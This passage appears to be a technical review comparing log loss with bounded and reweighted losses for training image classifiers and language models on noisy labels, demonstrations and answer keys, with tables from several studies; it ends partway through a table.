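The advantage is smaller or absent when the errors follow a pattern. With 40% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, where they relabelled trucks as cars and swapped cats and dogs, networks trained with log loss reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the intermediate loss and 45.5% for expected-misclassification loss. They suspect that the networks gave the wrong labels high probabilities because the mislabelled classes are so similar. A loss that discounts low-probability labels cannot reduce the influence of those wrong labels.

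### When correct examples are plentiful

Networks trained with log loss can also learn from data with far more wrong labels than any of these experiments used. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correctly labelled example and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network trained with log loss classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. With ten, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With five, the right class was among a network's top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images.

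Most experiments on label noise add wrong labels and remove correct ones at the same time. For example, corrupting 80% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels adds 40,000 wrong labels and leaves only 10,000 correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

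The main results in "Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise" depend partly on how the datasets were built. The paper reused the same images, so each MNIST digit appeared once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one. A network cannot memorise 101 conflicting labels for one image. It minimises log loss by predicting their frequencies, about 0.109 for the true class and 0.099 for each of the others, so the most probable class is still the right one. Repeating the experiment with new images for the wrong labels gave essentially the same accuracy, but that check started from 2,500 correct labels, which left enough MNIST images for only 23 wrong labels per correct one.

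They also worked out what happens if a network could average over all possible random labels at each step. With α random labels for every correct one, the loss is then proportional to

(log loss on the true label) + α × (average log loss over all the classes)

A small network trained on MNIST with this formula, and no wrong labels, lost no accuracy as α grew. With real wrong labels it did lose accuracy, but less with larger batches, where more of the labels' random effects cancel out. So the average effect of uniform noise is harmless here even under log loss, and the damage comes from the particular wrong labels that happen to be in each batch.

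This result is a counterexample to the idea that log loss fails whenever many labels are wrong. It is weaker evidence about heavily misclassified points, because with 100 random labels for each clean one there may be hardly any such points. A network that gives every class a probability of about 0.1 has a log loss of about 2.3 on each label, right or wrong. A small share of errors in otherwise clean data produces more heavily misclassified points, because the network becomes confident and gives the wrong labels very low probabilities.

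With 20 wrong labels per correct one, the networks remained accurate even when the errors favoured particular classes, as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any other. Accuracy fell when another label became equally common.

### Recent results on artificial noise

In the most useful recent comparison, from June 2026, Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer network on CIFAR-100, again with settings chosen at 80% uniform noise. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs.

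| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100, 80% uniform | CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 69.7% | 32.6% | 47.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% |
| Expected misclassification | 84.3% | 47.9% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| (1 − p^q)/q | 74.3% | 39.9% | 56.4% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Active Negative Loss | 87.3% | 61.3% | 61.8% | 28.1% | 45.4% |
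| Unhinged loss | 86.2% | 50.5% | 59.9% | 21.0% | 42.6% |
| α-MAE | 88.2% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 29.9% | 42.0% |

Under uniform noise, the newer losses perform much better than log loss. Expected-misclassification loss performs very poorly on CIFAR-100, even with clean labels, and the newer losses avoid this problem. Under class-dependent noise, log loss performs as well as the best of the newer losses.

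The results in the last column change considerably with a different learning-rate schedule. In these experiments, the learning rate fell gradually throughout training. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tried keeping it constant for 95% of training and then dividing it by ten. Under class-dependent noise, this raised accuracy from 45.5% to 49.1% with log loss, but from 42.6% to 64.8% with the unhinged loss and from 42.0% to 65.0% with α-MAE. The gradual schedule spends longer at a low learning rate, which probably gives the network more opportunity to fit individual wrong labels.

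The schedule also changed the ranking under uniform noise. At 40% noise, the four retested alternatives to log loss from the table all scored between 64% and 66%, while log loss scored 50.6%. At 80%, the (1 − p^q)/q loss rose from 21.5% to 38.5% and overtook α-MAE. This 17-point gain is larger than any the table shows from replacing log loss on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate. Small differences between the newer losses are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another. The gap between log loss and the whole group is more convincing because it appears under both schedules.

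### Results on human and web labels

CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 photographs with labels from human annotators, including their mistakes. Ye and colleagues tested losses on its noisiest set of labels with an eight-layer network, and Wei and colleagues did so with a 40-layer one.

| Loss | Eight-layer network | 40-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 61.4% | 72.9% |
| Expected misclassification | 72.8% | 53.3% |
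| Log loss plus reversed cross-entropy | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| (1 − p^q)/q | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| Log loss with limited logits | not tested | 82.1% |
| Active Negative Loss with class-balance penalty | 81.2% | not tested |

Expected-misclassification loss is 11 points ahead of log loss in one column and 20 points behind it in the other, on the same images and labels. The columns differ in network, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, and the paper's results don't show which of these caused the reversal. The compromises between the two losses beat both of them in each column.

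Limiting the logits also raised accuracy with expected-misclassification loss from 53.3% to 82.8%, slightly above log loss with the same limit. The choice between the two losses hardly matters once the logits are limited, which suggests that the formula of the loss does not determine how well a network resists wrong labels.

On the human labels for CIFAR-100, the gains over log loss are smaller when the baseline is better trained. Ye and colleagues report an accuracy of 48.6% for log loss and 57.0% for their best loss. Wei and colleagues report 55.7% for log loss and 58.6% for log loss with limited logits. Expected-misclassification loss reached only 3.2% in the tests by Ye and colleagues.

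The differences in accuracy shrink when fewer labels are wrong. CIFAR-10N also has a cleaner set of labels that combines the annotators' answers. On that set, all six noise-resistant losses that Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared scored between 89.2% and 90.7%. Animal-10N contains online photographs of ten easily confused animals, and about 8% of its labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues report 78.9% accuracy on it for log loss and 80.7% for Active Negative Loss.

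Results are similar for photographs collected through web searches. Both groups trained on the first 50 classes of WebVision and tested on the matching ImageNet classes. Ye and colleagues, using a 50-layer network, report 58.6% accuracy for log loss and 65.6% for the better version of their own loss. Wei and colleagues got 60.8% from log loss with only 18 layers, and 63.8% after limiting the logits. Their log-loss network reached 62.6% at its best epoch, so stopping then would have closed more than half of that gap.

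### What is left for the loss to do

Training only on examples whose labels look right, known as sample selection, can matter more than the shape of the loss. The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from Zhang and Sabuncu's rule of ignoring labels to which the network assigns a probability below 0.5. Without early stopping, this rule raised the accuracy of their intermediate loss from 64.8% to 79.1%. At the best epoch, it added only half a percentage point at the same noise rate, presumably because the network had not yet memorised many wrong labels.

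Pretraining seems to reduce the importance of the loss further. Clothing-1M has a million photographs from shopping websites, and nearly 40% of the labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it on these photographs for ten more epochs. Log loss reached 68.1% accuracy, and the best of three alternatives reached 69.9%. A pretrained network already has useful features, so it has less to learn from the noisy labels. But the training was also short, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of pretraining from that of stopping early.

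The choice of loss therefore matters when someone trains a network from scratch, for a long time, on data with many errors. A compromise such as α-MAE or log loss with limited logits is then much safer than expected-misclassification loss, with which the network may not learn the task at all. The choice matters much less when the data has few errors, training stops at a good point, or the network is pretrained.

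### Does any experiment isolate a single point?

None of these experiments measures how much one heavily misclassified point affects the error surface under each loss. They change thousands of labels at once, and switching the loss changes the weight of every example, including correctly labelled ones, so a difference in final accuracy could come from the outliers, from slower memorisation in general, or from a learning rate that suits one loss better.

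Arpit and colleagues came closest to measuring the influence of individual examples. They trained a small network on 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits and calculated how much a slight change to each training image would alter the loss later in training. Only some of the images had a large effect when the data were real, but nearly all did when the data were random. This shows that influence can be very uneven, but they used only log loss and did not look at single wrong labels among correct ones.

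Zhang and Sabuncu's selection rule is better evidence about cause, because it removes the low-probability examples and leaves the loss on the others unchanged. The 14-point gain shows that those examples were harmful as a group. It doesn't show that any one of them had an enormous effect, and the training loss already limited their influence.

Results with the unhinged loss suggest that robustness doesn't require badly misclassified examples to have a weak pull. In the CIFAR-10 experiments above, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bounded this loss by rescaling each image's logits to a fixed length. The rescaling hardly reduces the pull of a badly misclassified image. With ten classes, an image whose logits point entirely to one wrong class has about 99% of the largest pull possible for logits of the same length before rescaling, while a perfectly classified image has none. In this respect the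 loss is much more like log loss than expected-misclassification loss, yet training with it gave 86.2% accuracy with 40% noise, compared with 69.7% for log loss.

A direct test would be to use each loss to train many pairs of networks whose training data differ in one label, then compare the networks in each pair. Overall accuracy would be too crude a measure, because it often varies by several tenths of a point between runs with the same settings. It would be more informative to compare predictions for images similar to the mislabelled one with predictions for all the others, which would show whether the error had spread or the network had only memorised it.

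## Fine-tuning language models on imperfect demonstrations

Expected-misclassification loss does worst when a network starts from random weights and gives nearly every label a low probability. A language model pretrained on much of the web starts from a better position. Since 2025, several groups have tried the loss on such models, and some report large gains over log loss in mathematics. They often attribute the gains to noise in the training text, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains.

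### One solution, hundreds of labels

Given the text so far, a language model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It is therefore a classifier, often with more than 100,000 classes. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on demonstrations, such as maths problems with worked solutions. Each token of a solution is the recorded label of one training example, whose input is the problem and the solution up to that token.

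As with speech transcripts, log loss reflects the chance of reproducing the whole solution exactly, while expected-misclassification loss reflects the expected number of mismatched tokens.

A good solution can contain many improbable tokens because there are many ways to write it. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (Yu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "essentially", which a writer could replace with "basically" or "roughly". A model that can solve the problem may still be unable to predict which word the demonstrator chose. Li and colleagues measured label probabilities on NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems with worked solutions, before any fine-tuning. Their four models gave between 73% and 81% of the solution tokens a probability above 0.55. At those rates, a 400-token solution has roughly 75 to 110 tokens at or below 0.55.

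Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, linked improbable text to bad demonstrations. They trained models to write headlines for news articles and checked 300 of the training headlines by hand. Of these, 35% contained facts, such as the day of the week, that were missing from the text the model was given, so it would have had to invent them. The average log loss was 34.3 on those headlines and 20.5 on the rest.

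Kang and Hashimoto's method first trains on all the data with log loss, because early losses are a poor guide to which headlines are bad. It then skips any headline whose log loss is above a cut-off, which it keeps adjusting to drop a fixed share of the data. They dropped 60%, far more than the share with invented facts. Compared with ordinary log loss, this raised a quality score based on human ratings from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. They acknowledge that the method favours headlines that are easy to predict.

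### Multiplying log loss by the probability

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reduce the influence of single tokens instead of dropping whole examples. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's log loss by its label probability p:

−[p] × ln p

The brackets mean that training treats this p as a constant when computing the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to p is then −p × (1/p) = −1, the same as for −p and 1 − p. Dynamic Fine-Tuning is therefore exactly gradient descent on expected-misclassification loss, with a logit weight of p(1 − p).

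The weight p must be held constant when differentiating. Otherwise the slope of −p ln p would be −ln p − 1, which is positive whenever p is below 1/e (about 0.37), and gradient descent would make every demonstration token below that threshold even less probable.

Wu and colleagues derive the method from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and learns from a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else. A model that reproduces it with probability p gets the reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Log loss gives the demonstration full weight no matter how small p is, which amounts to multiplying the reward by 1/p. Multiplying the loss by p removes this factor. For a whole solution, p would be close to zero, which would make the calculation unstable, so Wu and colleagues apply the correction to each token separately.

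They argue that the factor 1/p makes gradients excessively large when p is small. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) go further and call the effect gradient explosion. Both descriptions are exaggerated, because softmax keeps the gradient with respect to a token's logit below 1 in magnitude, as it does for an outlier in an image classifier.

Log loss can still give improbable tokens a large share of the total pull. Suppose 80% of tokens have a label probability of 0.95 and the other 20% have 0.2, for an average of 0.8. These improbable tokens then account for 80% of the total pull under log loss and 46% under expected-misclassification loss.

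Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 NuminaMath problems. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6% | 9.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
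| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

On some of the harder benchmarks, fine-tuning with log loss lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 15.9% of a set of olympiad problems before fine-tuning, 12.6% after fine-tuning with log loss and 27.1% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

### Familiar problems and unfamiliar puzzles

Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied when each loss works better. They rank tasks by a model's prior knowledge, measured as the mean probability it assigns to the training labels before fine-tuning. This mean is about 0.8 for maths and between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical questions. For most models, it is only 0.01 for text puzzles that show a word in large letters built from keyboard characters.

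The table gives average benchmark accuracy for maths and medicine, and the share of exact answers for the puzzles.

| Task | Model | Mean label probability | Before | Log loss | Expected misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.8 | 0.9% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
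| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

LLaMA-3.1-8B appears in all three tasks, so the reversal is not just a difference between models.

The failure on the puzzles may come from the same slow learning that affects image classifiers with many classes, where labels also start with very low probabilities. In support of this explanation, Li and colleagues also found that, after training on the puzzles, the mean label probability on the training data was higher with log loss than with expected-misclassification loss, even though minimising expected-misclassification loss is equivalent to maximising that mean. On maths, expected-misclassification loss gave the higher mean.

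Slow learning can't fully explain the results, though, because expected-misclassification loss also made the puzzle answers worse than they were before training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9 out of 100 for similarity to the right answer before training, 82.5 after training with log loss and 10.2 after training with expected-misclassification loss. One possible reason is that expected-misclassification loss favours the most common label when the input doesn't determine the label, so a model that can't read the drawings may give much the same guess every time.

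Li and colleagues also reuse the (1 − p^q)/q family. Accuracy on maths rises with q until q is about 1, then stays level up to q = 10. Accuracy on the puzzles is highest at q = 0.1, the lowest value they tried.

The most informative experiment kept log loss but ignored every token whose probability was below 0.2. On maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B then reached 38.2%, slightly more than with expected-misclassification loss. The three other models came within a point of their scores with that loss. Since the remaining tokens kept their usual weights, the improbable tokens must cause much of the gap between the two losses. In a related test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the least probable 10% of tokens accounted for most of the damage. Li and colleagues conclude that for a strong model, such tokens are mainly noise.

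Li and colleagues report the same trend in general instruction-following. In automated comparisons of two models' answers, the one trained with expected-misclassification loss won 42% of the time with 3 billion parameters, 49% with 7 billion and 57% with 14 billion. They attribute it to the strength of the starting model, but they also used a learning rate 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest, which may have contributed.

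### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues support their account with a theorem about gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem compares how quickly two losses begin to reduce the model's expected error on the true next token. The true token is a fresh draw from the real distribution of continuations, so it may differ from the token in the demonstration.

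Log loss is steeper in p everywhere than expected-misclassification loss. For any two losses that differ in this way, in a simplified setting, the flatter loss reduces the error at least as fast as the steeper one if the model is strong, and the steeper loss reduces it at least as fast if the model is weak.

A weak model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a strong model, the theorem's conditions apply to the sum of the probabilities it gives to the true token and the recorded one. For every input, this sum must be at least 0.55 with a chance of 70% or more. It must also lie between 0.55 and 0.95 often enough to leave room for improvement. On NuminaMath, 73% to 81% of tokens had a probability above 0.55, which gives the first condition some support. However, that share is an average over all tokens, while the theorem requires the condition to hold for each input.

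The theorem covers only the first instant of training. It also depends on the true and recorded tokens differing at least some of the time. To see why, suppose training moves the logits at a single position directly. If the recorded token is the true one, log loss raises its probability faster, and so reduces the error faster, however strong the model is. Expected-misclassification loss can gain an advantage only when the two tokens differ. For instance, if the model gives the true token a probability of 0.6 and the recorded one 0.1, a small step under log loss lowers the true token's probability ten times as fast as one under expected-misclassification loss.

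The two tokens can differ because the demonstration contains a mistake or because there were two good ways to continue. The theorem applies equally to both cases, so it can't show that improbable tokens are errors.

### Sharper sampling

Part of the gain on maths may come from how these studies generate answers. Before a program samples a token, it can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's own probabilities. At temperatures near 0, it almost always picks the most probable token.

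Wu and colleagues tested maths at temperature 1, as did Li and colleagues. At this temperature, the model regularly picks unlikely tokens, and a single bad one can spoil a solution. Expected-misclassification loss exaggerates the probability of the most likely token, so it can prevent many of these errors without teaching the model any mathematics. Li and colleagues tested medicine and the puzzles at temperature 0, where exaggerated probabilities give no such advantage. Temperature may therefore explain some of the difference in their results between tasks.

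Results from Yu, Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 NuminaMath problems and sampled 16 solutions to each test problem at temperature 1. These are the averages over their five benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy of a single attempt | At least one of 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 57.3% |
| Log loss | 23.4% | 57.2% |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 34.6% | 53.8% |

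With Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the model produced correct solutions much more often, but it solved slightly fewer problems. For a second model, Qwen3-8B, the method also raised single-attempt accuracy, from 25.1% with log loss to 38.6%. The figures for 16 attempts were almost equal, at 56.0% and 56.7%.

Li and colleagues found something similar but did not comment on it. Their best maths results came from training on only the 10% of tokens to which the model already assigned the highest probabilities. Those probabilities were presumably close to 1, so the model had little to learn from these tokens, whichever loss they used.

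Li, He and colleagues (2026) add more direct evidence in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They first fine-tune with log loss, then freeze everything the model has learned and adjust only how strongly each learned change applies. This second stage doesn't use the recorded labels and only makes the predictions more concentrated. On maths, the result beat Dynamic Fine-Tuning by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points for three models. The adjustments can also reverse a learned change, so they do more than lower the temperature. Even so, the models had evidently learned more from log loss than their accuracy before the second stage suggested.

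The size of the gain also varies between laboratories. Gan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and got 60.7% on the MATH benchmark with log loss and 64.4% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning. On a 500-problem subset of the same benchmark, Wu and colleagues had reported 43.8% and 64.9%. The two Dynamic Fine-Tuning scores nearly agree, so almost all the difference is in the log loss scores. Across six benchmarks, Gan and colleagues found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning led by an average of 2.9 points for this model, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.8 for a DeepSeek model.

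Gan and colleagues' own method multiplies a token's log loss by p only if p is below a threshold. This resembles partial Huberisation, except that the logit weight drops suddenly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the weight falls from 0.9 just above it to 0.09 just below. The method also trains on groups of scored responses, so its overall results don't isolate the effect of the threshold.

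### One probability, several kinds of token

A token with a label probability of 0.05 may be a mistake, one of 20 equally good wordings, or a fact the model hasn't learned yet. Dynamic Fine-Tuning gives it the same weight in every case. Several methods from 2026 are meant to improve on this by also using entropy, which measures how widely a prediction is spread. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has an equal share.

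Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, focus on tokens with low probability and low entropy, where the model assigns high probability to a different token from the one in the demonstration. They call these tokens confident conflicts. When they ignored tokens in the bottom 15% on both measures, fine-tuning did almost no damage to the model's general abilities. Their full method multiplies each token's log loss by the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

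Yu, Wei and colleagues treat the same tokens in the opposite way. Their method, RankTuner, sorts the vocabulary by probability and gives the recorded token extra weight if it ranks much lower than a random draw from the model would on average. They regard a confident mismatch as a critical failure, as when a model assigns a very high probability to the answer 6 and the demonstration has 5.

The table shows how much weight each method gives the log loss of two tokens, both with a label probability of 0.05. The model gives the remaining 0.95 to one other token in the first case and splits it equally among 19 others in the second.

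| Method | Confident conflict | 20 equal options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamic Fine-Tuning | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning | 0.07 | 1 |
| RankTuner, as used for maths | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Either policy can be right, because a demonstration that conflicts with a confident prediction may be wrong or may correct the model's mistake. Entropy can distinguish such a conflict from a free choice of wording, but it cannot show whether the model or the demonstration is correct.

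Diao and colleagues tested their method on about 19,000 maths solutions written by a much larger model, all with correct answers. They also measured how much general ability the fine-tuned models kept.

| Model and test | Before | Log loss | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
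| GLM4-9B, maths | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning did worse than log loss on maths for all three models, and worse on the general tests for two of them. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that expected-misclassification loss suits strong models. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, which may have left less to gain from sharper predictions. The solutions also came from a stronger model and had correct answers, so their improbable tokens may more often have been worth learning.

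Dynamic Fine-Tuning can also do badly outside the subject of the training data. Yu, Wei and colleagues report that after training on the math dataset NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 42.3% of a set of school science questions with log loss, 26.5% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 53.6% with RankTuner.

### Demonstrations known to be wrong

To test whether improbable tokens are errors, Yu, Wei and colleagues created known errors by inserting an irrelevant sentence into the middle of 100 out of 1,000 NuminaMath solutions. They then ranked all the tokens by label probability. The least probable tenth contained 40% of the inserted tokens, four times as many as expected by chance. But 97% of the tokens in that tenth came from the original solutions.

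Improbable tokens are therefore more likely than others to be noise, though most of them aren't this kind of noise. The test also shows that a model can assign fairly high probability to noise. An irrelevant sentence about exercise is still fluent English, so many of its words are easy to predict once it has begun. Real mistakes in maths, such as a wrong sign, may be even harder to spot. Yu, Wei and colleagues used the inserted sentences only to compare ways of scoring tokens, not to train models.

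In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, which produced 22,222 with the right final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They fine-tuned several models on one group or the other, using each loss in turn. On maths benchmarks, models trained only on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on right ones.

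The models even improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on those problems, which was about 13% before fine-tuning.

| Loss | Trained on right solutions | Trained on wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Expected misclassification | 35.4% | 34.1% |

Training on wrong solutions instead of right ones lowered scores by 1.8 points under log loss and 1.3 points under expected-misclassification loss, so the bounded loss offered hardly any extra protection. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the same model scored 1.6 points higher with wrong solutions than with right ones under log loss, but 1.0 point lower under expected-misclassification loss.

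One reason may be that a solution with a wrong answer still consists mostly of sound steps. The mistakes also came from a language model, so they were probably fluent and fairly likely, and a loss that gives less weight to unlikely tokens would barely discount them. Whatever the reason, these results make it unlikely that mistakes in the demonstrations explain the large gains on NuminaMath.

### Longer solutions

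Yu, Liang and colleagues also varied the length of the solutions, using three sets that averaged 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The shortest set came from NuminaMath. The longest came from a model that reasons at length before answering, and its solutions often contain words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a doubt about a step or a change of approach.

Expected-misclassification loss did better than log loss on the shortest solutions but much worse on the longest. Length may not be the only reason for this difference, because the shortest solutions came from a different source and the models trained on them for fewer epochs. Both losses also used the same training settings, which may have suited one better than the other.

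Their explanation is that changes of direction are hard to predict but essential to long reasoning. A model needs to learn to write "wait" at a useful moment, even if it would rarely have done so before. With expected-misclassification loss, such a token has almost as little influence on training as a misprint.

The models may also have failed to learn when to stop. After training on the longest solutions with expected-misclassification loss, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged more than 20,000 tokens per answer, over twice the length of the demonstrations. With log loss, they averaged about 14,000 and 13,000 tokens.

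## Learning from graded answers and human preferences that contain errors

A language model can also learn without demonstrations, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes solutions to a problem, a checker compares each final answer with an answer key, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. If the key contains errors or the checker misjudges an answer, training can reward wrong solutions or fail to reward correct ones. Models also learn from people's choices between two responses, and people sometimes choose the worse one.

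### Expected reward and log loss

Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Let p be the pass rate, the chance that an attempt matches the key. The expected reward is then p, so maximising it over many problems means minimising the average of 1 − p. This is expected-misclassification loss, with each problem as an example and the answer in the key as its label.

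Log loss has a slope of 1/p, so it would give a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 a hundred times as much weight as expected-misclassification loss does. But p is hard to compute because it is the sum of the probabilities of every solution that ends in the recorded answer. Nobody can list all these solutions, so training has to work from a sample of attempts.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which Tajwar and colleagues published in February 2026, gets round this with a small change. Each attempt has a direction in which the weights could move to make it more likely. Averaging these directions over successful attempts only gives the slope of ln p. If K of N attempts succeed, the two updates are

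expected reward: (sum of the K successful directions) / N

MaxRL: (sum of the K successful directions) / K

If no attempt succeeds, neither MaxRL nor expected-reward training learns from the problem. Dividing by K, the number of successful attempts, gives, on average, the slope of log loss with its series cut off after N terms, where N is the total number of attempts. More attempts therefore bring MaxRL closer to log loss, but they only make the expected-reward update less random.

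GRPO, the most common method in this field, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When the group is large, this gives a problem a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate p | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, 16 terms | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
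| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO weights hard problems by about 1/√p, which is the slope of Zhang and Sabuncu's intermediate loss at q = 0.5, so experiments with GRPO don't test plain expected reward. GRPO also gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves, and Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this makes the model's solutions less varied.

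### What the extra weight achieves

The clearest test used ImageNet, where log loss is easy to compute. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 by sampling guesses at the class and rewarding correct ones. Training on plain expected reward made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of guesses per image. This is because an untrained network hardly ever guesses right among 1,000 classes, so expected-misclassification loss starts slowly, and sampling makes this worse. With enough guesses, MaxRL came close to ordinary log-loss training.

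They then trained a small network on a million computer-generated mazes, with 4 to 128 attempts per maze. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat an expected-reward method with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. In a third experiment, they trained a 360-million-parameter language model for up to 50 passes through the same school maths problems. The other methods peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end.

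The larger models tested were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 maths problems with 16 attempts at each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts across four benchmarks. Its advantage was larger when the model could make many attempts and a perfect checker picked out a correct one. In that setting, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as MaxRL.

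*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every possible threshold as a separate pass mark.

Putting more weight on hard problems does not always help. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) studies weights of p^(−γ), where p is a problem's pass rate. These weights correspond to Zhang and Sabuncu's family with q = 1 − γ. Zheng concludes from a theoretical analysis that the best γ depends on the benchmark, on how easily each problem's pass rate moves, and on noise in the updates. When one attempt in 16 succeeds, MaxRL's update is 16 times as large as the update under expected reward, and so is the noise in it.

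### When the key is wrong

All of this assumes that answers graded as correct really are correct, even when they are rare. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each of two problems. Eight attempts match the answer key on the first problem, where the key is right, and one matches it on the second, where the key is wrong. Under expected reward, the successful attempts have total weights of 8/16 and 1/16, so the problem with the right key counts eight times as much. Under MaxRL both totals are 1. The extra weight that helps a model learn from rare correct solutions therefore also reinforces rare errors just as strongly.

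Apparently no published study has compared the two weightings on the same wrong answer keys, so the expected harm is a prediction from the formulas. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors, and its table of training outcomes contains no such comparison.

The formulas also limit an outlier's influence. With 16 terms, MaxRL's weight never exceeds 16. If the answer key is wrong and the model gives the key's answer once in a million attempts, about one in 62,500 groups of 16 attempts will contain that answer, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Extreme outliers, which should do the most damage under log loss, are nearly harmless here because training can reinforce only answers the model produces.

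Plausible errors in the recorded answers are the dangerous ones. If we treat the recorded answer as a class with its own logit, MaxRL with 16 terms puts the most weight on that logit at a pass rate of about 0.16, where the weight is 0.79, compared with 0.14 under expected reward.

### Wrong answers the model gives, and ones it never gives

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems and corrupted a share of the answer keys with either "inactive" or "active" errors. Inactive errors were strings the model was unlikely to write. Active errors were wrong answers the model had just given, so at least one attempt always earned a false reward. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks and three broader tests. Before training, the model scored 24.8 on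 the maths benchmarks and 27.7 on the broader tests.

| Share of wrong keys | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Broader tests, inactive | Broader tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
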